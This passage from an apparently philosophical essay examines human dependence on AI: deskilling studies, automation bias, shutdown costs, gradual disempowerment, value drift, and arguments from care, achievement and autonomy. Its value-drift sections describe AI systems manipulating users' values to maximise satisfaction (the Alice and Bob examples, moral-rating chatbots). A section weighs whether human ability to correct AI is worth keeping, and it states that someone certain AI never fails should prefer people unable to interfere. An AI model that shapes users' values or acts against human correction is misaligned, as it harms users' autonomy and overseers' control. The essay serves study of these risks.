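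### Skills that nobody practises

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial automation, explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) how automation erodes the human skills it relies on. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But an operator who only watches gets no practice, so she is rusty when she has to take over, and the abnormal situation calls for more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her day had learned to do the job by hand before it was automated, and that their successors would lack that experience. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would get so little practice.

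Making an AI system more reliable can make people worse at correcting it. Suppose that in the model *p*, the yearly chance of a failure, falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, and that people who could once correct nine failures in ten (*dc* = 0.9) lose the ability to correct any (*dc* = 0) as a result. The yearly chance of a lasting loss, *p*(1 − *dc*), stays at 0.0001, so people are no safer even though the system is ten times as reliable.

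The main evidence that experienced professionals lose skill in this way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths that might become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that detects such growths, and their doctors then used it in some procedures but not in others. Budzyń and colleagues compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The doctors detected at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

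Something other than AI use might explain the drop in adenoma detection. The study was observational, and Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. However, the later group included more men, in whom the doctors were more likely to find adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. The doctors found advanced adenomas at almost exactly the same rate as before, so they may mostly have missed the less dangerous ones. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians' unaided work gets worse after they use AI.

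A larger Norwegian trial found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had the AI and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the change was not significant after adjusting for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

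The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues observe that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when their unaided work declined, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill, since it made no detectable difference to their results while they had it. If the loss does fade, doctors at a hospital whose AI breaks down next year could regain their skill, but people in the tended society could not, because they never had it.

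Whether people who grow up with AI acquire skills in the first place, then, matters more for permanent dependence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. On average, the assisted programmers learned less and did not finish significantly faster.

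Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that even fifteen minutes with AI can make people perform worse without it. In their first experiment, participants solved twelve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that would give the answer on request, and then three more problems alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the last three, against 74 per cent for those who never had it. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, and the chatbot could have helped weak participants avoid being dropped. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of ability beforehand, the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. This time, participants who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about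 the same as people with no chatbot. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers become less willing to struggle. In the first experiment, chatbot users skipped more of the last three problems than other participants. In the second, the difference across all chatbot users was not statistically significant, but those who had mostly asked for answers skipped 13 per cent, against 7 per cent for people with no chatbot.

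Other studies also suggest that the effect depends on how people use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary version did 17 per cent worse in a later exam than students who had practised without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did not do detectably worse. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised people's unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support any claim about whole populations, in either direction.

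A good AI tutor could therefore keep people competent, but only if they still had a reason to study. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over, which may be well before AI can do the work. The decline might also be hard to see because, as Fan points out, records of AI use show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it. A country could report higher output every year while fewer and fewer of its people could do the work unaided. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did better with it than they later did alone. They also solved fewer puzzles per minute afterwards than people who had never asked (3.42 against 3.86), though weaker solvers may have been more likely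 to ask.

### Checking work one could not do

Anyone can notice a power cut, but some failures are much harder to notice, such as a new medicine that takes three years off everyone's life, or a budget that slowly diverts money to something nobody asked for. Somebody has to check the AI's work to find these failures, and dependent people would be checking work they could not do themselves.

People most want help from AI where human experts are scarce or unreliable, but that is also where they are least able to tell whether the AI is still doing well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call this a "dependency trap". In one study, they gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, and told them it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first had to read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This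 helped them when GPT-4 was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants could research GPT-4's answers online, and they became more confident in those answers, including the incorrect ones.

Earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. People can beat a model this way as long as they can answer some questions that it can't. They would lose this advantage as models improved, and lose it faster if they were also forgetting what they knew.

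People also let errors through because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

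Automation bias seems to be weaker among people who know the subject and care about the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not had all recruited experts to do something close to their normal work. Five of the nine that did had used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had reason to hurry. This is somewhat reassuring about today's hospitals, where doctors still know medicine. Members of the tended society would be more like the online workers, though they would care whether the medicine was safe.

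Even experts do not always improve on AI or catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes several randomised trials in which doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform AI working alone. It also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI provided visual explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 106 experiments and found that when AI was better than people at a task, adding a person typically made the results worse (as summarised by Recchia and colleagues).

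Human checks on AI can be worth keeping even after AI becomes better than people, because they can prevent rare disasters. People may well be right to stop checking routine cases, but the average result over those cases is a poor measure of how useful a check is against disasters. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI once a month lowers the average, but she is still well worth employing if, once in her career, she stops it from poisoning a city.

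It is less clear whether using AI makes people worse at checking than they were before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports one experiment in which people's accuracy on new items, measured just after they had used AI, declined over several weeks. It also reports an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found no such decline.

The tended society could also have AI systems check one another. A second system might detect faults that no human expert would, so *d* could stay high even if nobody understood medicine. But the second system might have the same fault as the first, particularly if the same developer trained both on similar data. People who could not judge the first system's work would also have to take the second's on trust.

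### A shutdown too costly to use

Suppose the members of the tended society discover that their medical AI has a flaw that kills one patient in a thousand. They have a working off switch, but no human doctor could take over. They would be right to leave the system on, because switching it off would kill far more people. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people may retain the authority and the technical means to stop a system while lacking any workable alternative to it. In the model, *c* can therefore be close to zero even when people keep formal control and make sensible decisions.

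The law currently does little to prevent this. According to *The Law of Stop*, existing rules on emergencies and recovery do not require providers of essential services to be able to operate those services without AI. The EU AI Act lists backup plans as one way developers "may" make a system robust. *The Law of Stop* proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services going when their AI stops. It also proposes a delay before certain actions become irreversible. For example, a bank would hold a large transfer for some time before settling it, so that an authorised person could cancel it.

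A delay like this raises *c* without anybody having to learn a trade. So does keeping an older version of the AI in reserve, or running several systems from different makers, any one of which could take over the hospitals. These measures expose a gap in the third premise, because people who cannot do without AI may still be able to do without any particular AI system. The tended society could be completely dependent on AI without being very fragile, unless all its systems were likely to fail at once or for the same reason.

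### Losing the leverage that comes from being needed

To replace one AI system with another, someone must have the power to order the change and a reason to do so for the public's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose this power even if no AI system malfunctions.

They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. A firm that wants workers and customers has to offer them something, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated.

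If AI does the work, institutions no longer have this reason to look after people. It also becomes harder for people to steer institutions deliberately, because people without jobs have little to spend and can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues add that these losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politicians who might otherwise have protected those workers. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and that Western states have treated their citizens well because they needed them.

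This mechanism differs from the others because the AI systems may be doing exactly what their operators tell them. A ministry that no longer needs healthy taxpayers might instruct its AI to spend less on clinics, and the AI might comply. People would notice the clinics getting worse but have no way to make the ministry care. By the definition used here, such an AI is not reliably aligned, because it doesn't act in line with the interests of the people affected. But a developer who tested only whether it followed instructions would find nothing wrong.

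People could lose their leverage without becoming dependent. Farmers who still knew how to farm would lose it if AI could grow the same food for a tenth of the price, but they could still feed themselves and so refuse to cooperate. Dependence takes away that option, because people who can't feed themselves have to accept whatever terms the institutions offer.

It is uncertain how much being needed protects people. Governments spend large sums on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich, although it was already one when the oil was discovered. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners and Norwegians both live in societies that still need most of their adults, so neither case shows what would happen in a society that needed none. Duvenaud compares future people to the English aristocracy, who owned land and had political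 connections but largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He concedes that he cannot conclusively explain why people could not keep receiving a small share of the AI economy forever, but he claims that they would be very vulnerable, which is enough for an argument about fragility.

### The risks people run without AI

The argument so far covers only the risks from AI. A self-reliant humanity might destroy itself in a nuclear war or lose most of its people to a pandemic, and a capable AI might prevent both. Suppose the yearly chance of a lasting catastrophe from causes other than AI failure is *b* while people run things themselves, and falls to *b*′ once AI runs them. Dependence then increases the total risk only if *p*(1 − *dc*) is greater than *b* − *b*′.

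The table compares three arrangements, again with invented numbers. It assumes that *b* is 0.0015, that AI reduces it to 0.0003, and that *p* is 0.001.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk from other causes | Yearly risk from AI failure | Chance of loss in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People manage without AI | 0.0015 | 0 | 78% |
| People depend on AI and cannot correct it (*dc* = 0) | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 73% |
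| People use AI and can correct it (*dc* = 0.9) | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 33% |

With these numbers, the objection succeeds against the claim that people would be safer without AI. The dependent society is slightly less likely to suffer a lasting loss than the self-reliant one, even though it can't correct any failures. But both are much more likely to suffer one than a society that uses AI and can still correct it. An AI system that can stop pandemics can presumably do so whether or not some people have kept their medical skills, so the benefits of AI do not by themselves justify losing the ability to correct it.

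The defender of dependence has to argue that the ability to correct AI is itself dangerous, and it could be. People who can overrule an AI system can do so by mistake, and people who can shut it down might do so because it is preventing a war they want to fight. In the table, being able to correct AI removes a risk of 0.0009 a year. This ability makes people safer on balance unless mistaken and malicious interference together add more risk than that.

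Nobody knows which of these risks would be larger. This uncertainty gives people some reason to keep their skills for now, since they could give them up later if the AI proved trustworthy but might be unable to regain them once lost. But the balance changes as the AI improves. If *p* fell to 0.0001, the ability to correct nine failures in ten would remove a risk of only 0.00009 a year, and a small amount of harmful interference would outweigh that benefit. If *p* were zero, every intervention would be pointless or harmful. Anyone who was certain that *p* was zero and cared only about safety ought to prefer that people were unable to interfere.

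## Value drift in AI systems and in the people who depend on them

Value drift is a gradual change in values that the people concerned would not endorse on reflection. Judging whether an AI system has failed requires a standard for what it ought to do, and so far that standard has been what people value. But people's values change too, and an AI system that runs most of a civilisation is bound to have some part in changing them. Drift can occur in the AI systems while people's values stay the same, in people while the AI systems adjust to them, or in both at once, and who could notice it depends on which of these is happening.

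### How a custom might disappear

Suppose the founders of the tended society believed that nobody should die alone. When they handed the hospitals over to AI, they asked it to call the family whenever a patient was near the end, at any hour, and to keep beds for relatives. The AI did this, but it found that relatives who sat through a bad night grieved harder for months afterwards, so it began offering to call in the morning instead. Some families accepted and were grateful.

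In their children's generation, most families chose the morning call, and the AI turned the empty family rooms into wards. The grandchildren had never seen anyone die and were frightened by the idea, so they asked the hospital to ring only when it was over. By the fourth generation, nobody talks about being with a relative who is dying, and almost everyone is satisfied with the hospitals. Dying people feel no pain, a machine talks kindly to them, and they would be embarrassed to have a daughter watching.

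The founders would have been appalled, and their great-grandchildren would probably think the old rule cruel if they came across it. Yet the hospital never acted against the wishes of a patient or a family.

### When only the AI changes

Imagine instead that families still wanted the call at night, but the AI stopped making it because it had come to care more about their sleep. Relatives would complain within a week. They would be judging the AI by their own unchanged values, and the only difficulty would be the one in the failure model, detecting and correcting the fault. They would find it much harder to notice a change in how the AI divided research money between two rare cancers.

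If only the AI's values change, the change may be for the better. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who wrote on the subject as a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. On this view, AI systems that always kept to people's present values would lock them in. Unless the relatives at the hospital could follow the AI's argument, they could not tell whether it had reasoned its way to something better or gone wrong, but they would at least know that it disagreed with them.

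### When people change and the AI follows

In the original story, what families want changes over time, partly because of what the AI offers them. The AI gives them what they want throughout, so there is no disagreement to notice.

An AI system can change its user's values without anyone intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

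Another of their examples quantifies the incentive. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 the first time and, because they turn him into a believer, at +100 from then on. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him produces a net gain from the third round onwards. The designers could instead score everything by Bob's initial values, which would protect him if he began as a sceptic. But if he began as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever stopped believing.

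Russell, one of the co-authors, expects that people's wish to keep their abilities will protect them from enfeeblement. The story of Alice shows how that protection could fail. If developers train a machine to satisfy people, and people who no longer care about their abilities are easier to satisfy, the machine has an incentive to make them care less.

There is some evidence that AI systems can change people's moral views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot told to shift their rating and others with a neutral chatbot. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts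 discussed with the neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because they found both chatbots equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice an attempt to influence them and still like whoever is making it. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle of the scale when people are asked again, and the chatbot always argued in that direction, although the researchers report analyses that rule this out as the explanation. At most, the experiment shows that an AI system can shift moral judgements when someone instructs it to. In the hospital story there was no such instruction, but judgements had much longer than one conversation to shift.

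A historian in the tended society could still notice the change by comparing people with their ancestors, and so could the AI, which has records of every call. Either would then have to explain why the ancestors' values should be the standard. Asking people whether their present values are really their own doesn't help much. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, counts a change as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. The grandchildren would feel that way about their dislike of deathbeds because they have never held any other view.

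Carroll and colleagues consider another standard, the values people would have developed if the AI had done nothing. This could work for a film recommender, because people can live without one. In the tended society, most people would starve without the AI, and the survivors' values would be a poor guide to what people still in its care ought to want. Permanent dependence therefore removes the most natural comparison for judging how the AI has changed people's values.

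### When both change together

Hospitals periodically replace their AI systems, and developers train the new ones on what people write and approve. A system trained by developers of the third generation will learn their idea of a good death. The old system would have had some reason to mention that families used to come, but the new one may treat the custom as a harmful superstition. The system and the people who use it then confirm each other's view, and no one who remembers the custom is alive to object.

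Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a related danger, in which people and their AI assistants agree with each other while both fall behind a changing world. In the model, a person's values are a point in space. Circumstances keep changing, and the values that would suit them best move at a steady speed *v*. The person learns from experience at rate *w* and so follows this moving target. The assistant updates its picture of the person at rate λ, and because it is always working from the past, it pulls the person back towards earlier values with strength α. In the long run, the distances settle at

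person behind the target = *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*)

assistant behind the person = *v*/λ

Only the first formula includes α, the strength of the pull. The distances below use the model's default rates (λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05) and are measured in steps of the target's movement.

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Person behind the target | Assistant behind the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 10 steps |
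| 0.1 | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 10 steps |

People can see only the right-hand column, which shows how close the assistant is to them. They trust the assistant and keep using it as long as it stays close, and it is equally close whether they are 20 steps out of date or 120. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In a simulation with a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, people under a weak pull soon recovered, while people under a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily. An assistant that updated its picture of the person faster would add less delay.

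This is a problem of too little change rather than value drift in the strict sense, but it shows how agreement between people and AI can hide an error they share. We can see the error in the model only because the modellers specified which values would suit the circumstances. They don't claim that those values are morally right, and they grant that resisting one's society can be a moral necessity. The members of the tended society have no such specification. They could compare their values with those in old books or those of a community that had always refused AI, but they would judge any differences by the values they now have.

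### Rousse on care

Alignment research commonly treats human values as something people already have and an AI system must discover and serve. Rousse thinks values come from care rather than existing ready-made. He uses "care" to mean being involved with something in a way that makes how it goes matter to you, whether or not you feel affection for it. He describes care as a set of four skills, and the founders of the tended society used all four to arrive at their rule about the dying.

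Receptivity is the ability to be moved by something before working out whether it is useful, as when people fall in love. A founder who sat up with her father might have been struck by how much her being there mattered to him. Articulation turns a vague concern into words that other people can use. Rousse's example is the phrase "sexual harassment", which helped women organise against something they had all experienced at work. "Nobody should die alone" helped the founders organise in the same way. Commitment under uncertainty is the willingness to stake oneself on something without any guarantee, even that one will still care about it later. Promising to come at any hour is one such commitment. Coordination means making requests and promises, holding one another to them, and repairing the damage when someone fails. A family needs it to arrange who sits with a dying man each night, and to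 forgive a brother who never turned up.

Rousse argues that caring about something is never finished, because there is always more to do and more that could go wrong, so the skills involved last only while people practise them. An AI system that settles every uncertainty and selects the best option in advance removes the occasions for practice. The skills then decay, and people become beings "to whom nothing really matters". Since values come from exercising these skills, people also stop producing values. Rousse concludes that designers should not only align AI with the values people already have but also build systems that support the practices through which values arise.

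Rousse offers no measurements of these skills, and the evidence that doctors and students lose ability by relying on AI concerns much narrower tasks. Dependence also may not lead to lost practice. People who no longer have to farm, for example, have more time to sit with their parents. In the hospital story, the morning call removed the occasion for care, and the AI could have done all the surgery without offering that call. He accepts that AI can support these skills as well as replace them. A society could therefore depend on AI for every vital function and go on caring, provided people still did the choosing, wording and arranging themselves. The danger is that an AI trained to satisfy people will keep offering to do those things too.

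If it does them, the human values that the AI is supposed to be aligned to gradually fade. This would look like success, because people who want only to be comfortable are easy to serve. A test of whether the AI gives people what they want would show better and better results as they came to want less. The AI could go on serving the few wants that remained, hold to the values people had before the decline, which is the lock-in that Bob suffered, or decide for itself what people ought to value. It would be odd to call any of these following human values in the sense the founders meant.

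The harm is partly instrumental. People who can no longer put a concern into words cannot tell the AI what to change, and people who care about little are unlikely to notice when it goes wrong. This part of the harm would disappear if the AI never needed correcting. But if Rousse is right that care makes life worth living, losing it would be bad in itself, however well the AI performed. Dependence would cause that loss but not consist in it, so on this argument dependence itself would be only instrumentally bad.

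Rousse's own account limits how much value care can have. He calls care morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does, and little would be lost if a cartel stopped caring. The claim that no life can go well without care is more plausible than the claim that care always makes a life better.

### Humans aligned with ants

Even people who kept all four skills might find that their values gave little guidance to an AI system that understood far more than they did. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer tests this by supposing that ants had aligned humans with their interests. The humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. Conitzer uses seven invented memoirs by these humans to ask whether the ants should be pleased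 with the result.

In the first, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. When disease kills the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because the ants never had a concept of medicine to pass on. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies. In a third, the humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may take only actions an ant could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

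The last two memoirs remove most of these restrictions. In one, the humans may do anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, while the ants stay on Earth in unchanged hills, though they might have liked to spread if slightly different hills were allowed. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out what ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact for the Council to discover, because an ant that could understand the question would have to be very different from an ant. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

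The collapse of the colonies from the fungus is less worrying for the tended society than it looks. The ants want their colonies to survive, and an antifungal helps them do that whether or not they understand it. The founders likewise chose to accept medicines they couldn't understand. The Council's problem is more serious because it concerns which goals to pursue. What ants want doesn't determine whether they should travel near the speed of light, and the founders' wishes may not determine what to do with possibilities that only an AI could think of. Someone has to decide, and if the AI does, it is no longer following the founders' values on that point, however loyal it is.

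Unlike ants, people can ask for an explanation and want to go on learning. Conitzer considers whether people could, with a great deal of help, still contribute usefully to an AI's decisions, though he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. His comparison to ants best fits people who have stopped asking for explanations. If Rousse is right about what dependence can do, a society looked after by AI might come to resemble the ants through its own decline as well as the AI's progress.

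### Telling drift from moral progress

A sceptic will say that values have always changed under outside influence. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and few people would say this disapproval is not really their own. The sceptic will conclude that the great-grandchildren's view of deathbeds is just as much theirs.

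One reply is that the Mormons had neighbours, critics and rival churches, whereas a single source influences everyone in the tended society. This reply assumes that the society's AI systems all influence people in the same direction, which might be false if several developers built them. It also assumes that earlier influences were acceptable because they were varied. The sceptic, however, assumes that the earlier changes in values were acceptable, and some, such as conversion at sword-point, were not.

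Not every change is drift, either. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would call that an improvement, and the abolition of slavery was a far greater one. But the appearance of progress alone is poor evidence that past changes were good because, as Forethought points out, modern people's values come from the same process as the changes they are judging. Values have, by definition, moved towards modern values. The great-grandchildren could likewise see steady progress in the hospital's history.

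The post *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* suggests a way to separate the two. Its clear examples of moral progress are changes that benefit people who were badly treated before, and anyone who knew all the facts would agree that they do. Other values, such as loyalty to extended family or the defence of one's honour, seem to change without improving. By this test the hospital made some progress, since everyone can agree that the relatives sleep better. But the founders and their great-grandchildren could know all the same facts and still disagree about whether dying alone is bad for the dying person. The test can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that people can recognise a benefit without already sharing the values in dispute.

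It may be easier to judge how a change came about than whether it was good. A change is less suspect if people could see where it was leading and could have slowed or reversed it. In the hospital, every family was free to refuse the morning call, so each step looks acceptable. But nobody saw where the steps led, and by the fourth generation, going back would have meant wanting something nobody had experienced. An AI that took the process seriously would have shown the second generation the trend and asked if they were happy with it.

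*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that alignment include measuring and limiting how AI systems influence the way people form preferences. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that AI must not prevent legitimate changes either. Both proposals require someone to decide which influences are acceptable, and after a few generations whoever decides will have grown up under the AI's influence. That is a reason to set the rules early, although rules set too early could lock in the mistakes of the people who wrote them.

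The most ambitious answer to value drift is to align AI with what people would endorse on reflection rather than what they want now. If the founders would have rejected the fourth generation's hospital after careful thought, such an AI might never have offered the morning call. This approach assumes that reflection would give one answer. Forethought argues that people who start from different views and reflect in different ways may reach different conclusions even if none of them makes a mistake. The founders and their great-grandchildren probably would, and the AI would have to choose whose reflection counted. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that even a fully informed person's preferences can change, so the same choice can arise within a single life.

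It also assumes that an AI can work out the result without people doing any of the reflecting. If Rousse is right about where values come from, the AI would be predicting the outcome of reflection that never happens. The prediction might be correct, and the hospital would then go back to ringing families in the middle of the night, but most of them would not come.

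## Agency, achievement and the use of human abilities

A daughter in the tended society might care a great deal about her sick father and still have nothing difficult to do for him, because machines diagnose him, operate on him and cook for him better than she could. Philosophers who think she has still lost something mainly argue that she accomplishes less than a daughter who nursed her father through an illness, or that she may have less say in how her own life goes.

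### The argument from achievement

1. A good life consists partly in achievement, which means doing difficult things competently through one's own effort.
2. Permanent dependence on AI removes achievement.
3. A life without achievement lacks something good in itself, even if the person living it never minds.
4. So permanent dependence is bad apart from its effects.

If the argument works, dependence is constitutively bad, because it includes the absence of achievement.

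Gwen Bradford, who wrote a book about what counts as an achievement, summarises her view in *Featured Philosop-her* (Bradford 2016). She holds that an achievement is a process that ends in a product, and that the process must be difficult and competent. The product need not have any value. Standing on top of Everest has no value in itself, yet the first ascent was a great achievement. Taking a helicopter to the summit is not much of an achievement because it isn't difficult, while a man with one arm who ties his shoelaces does achieve something. Competence leaves room for luck, as in the discovery of penicillin, but someone who reaches a goal with no idea what she is doing has not achieved it.

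Bradford explains why difficulty can make something good, even though people mostly avoid it, by appealing to perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Most perfectionists count reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. On this view, difficult work exercises the will and competent work exercises reason, so achievement is good whether or not anyone enjoys it. This supports the third premise as well as the first.

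Thomas Hurka explains the value of achievement differently, in his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas). He thinks it is good for a person's mind to match the world, which happens in knowledge, when the mind fits the world, and in achievement, when a person makes the world fit a plan. On his view, more elaborate plans make for better achievements, and he illustrates this with a scoring rule. Every goal a person achieves (other than by luck) scores one point, plus one for each other goal achieved as a means to it.

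Suppose each success scores one point, plus one for every smaller success that contributed to it. A farmer brings in a harvest by preparing a field and raising seedlings, each of which takes two smaller tasks. The four small tasks score one point each, the two middle ones three each, and the harvest seven, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated successes would score only 7. If hail destroys the crop, the farmer loses the seven points for the harvest and keeps 10. Someone who gets the same grain by asking an AI system for it scores 1. By this measure, people who only make requests lose nearly everything that achievement adds to a life.

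Hedonists reject the first premise. They say that achievement is good only because people enjoy it, and that a contented member of the tended society has lost nothing. The usual reply is that most people refuse the experience machine, though the surveys make that reply weaker than it once seemed. Bradford points instead to people who bake bread when they could easily buy better bread, or take up carpentry for pleasure. She argues that since leisure is time spent on things for their own sake, these hobbies show that people find difficulty worth choosing. A hedonist will answer that the bakers enjoy the struggle, or at least enjoy having finished. Hobbies can't settle this dispute because people seldom keep up a hobby that gives them no satisfaction.

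Bradford also considers the objection that, on her view, everyone has a reason to wash their clothes on a washboard. She replies that most people have more valuable achievements to pursue. This reply is weaker in the tended society, where people have no jobs to do or harvests to bring in, so she may have to accept that they have some reason to use a washboard. But she also counts bringing up a family and keeping a friendship as achievements, and people there could still pursue these.

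The second premise also has a problem, because people who can't feed themselves without AI can still learn the cello, prove a theorem or bring up a difficult child. By definition, dependence removes only the achievement of keeping people alive and civilisation running without AI. Condemning dependence on this ground requires showing that other achievements can't make up for that loss.

### The argument from autonomy

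1. It is good in itself for people to be the authors of their own lives, choosing for themselves among real options.
2. Permanent dependence on AI takes this authorship away.
3. So permanent dependence is bad apart from its effects.

Joseph Raz made the idea of authorship prominent in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he describes autonomy as an "ideal of self-creation" (quoted in Colburn). An autonomous person is part author of her life, but only part, because nobody chooses their parents or when they are born. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall treats autonomy as an element of well-being, so having it makes a person better off in at least one respect. He notes that many people also think autonomy matters independently of anyone's interests, as when a doctor has to respect a patient's refusal of treatment that would save her. Someone who held only this second view might not object to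 the dependence of the tended society's founders if they chose it freely, although their descendants never had the choice.

Raz gives two examples of people who lack autonomy. A man has fallen into a pit and will live there for good, with enough food and no pain, but he has only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or a little later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. Her choices are momentous, but they are all about staying alive, and she never has a chance to think about anything but escape.

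The woman on the island is entirely self-reliant, but that does not make her autonomous. A machine that kept away the animal that hunts her and brought her food would make her dependent, but it would also let her decide for the first time what to do with her life. Most people in history have lived more like her than like a modern professional, because farming for survival left them little time for anything else. Members of the tended society would not live as she does, but they could end up like the man in the pit if they stopped making any decisions that mattered.

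Dependence does remove society's option of living without AI, but Raz asks for an adequate range of options rather than every possible one. Nobody today can become a court alchemist, and few people feel less free as a result. Hurka argues in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) that a wide range is valuable because someone who picks one of ten careers is also responsible for turning down the other nine, and so determines more about her life than someone with only one career open to her. On this account, people determine slightly less about their lives when they lose an option and slightly more when they gain one. The members of a society that could no longer farm for itself but had opened a thousand other ways to live might well determine more about their lives overall.

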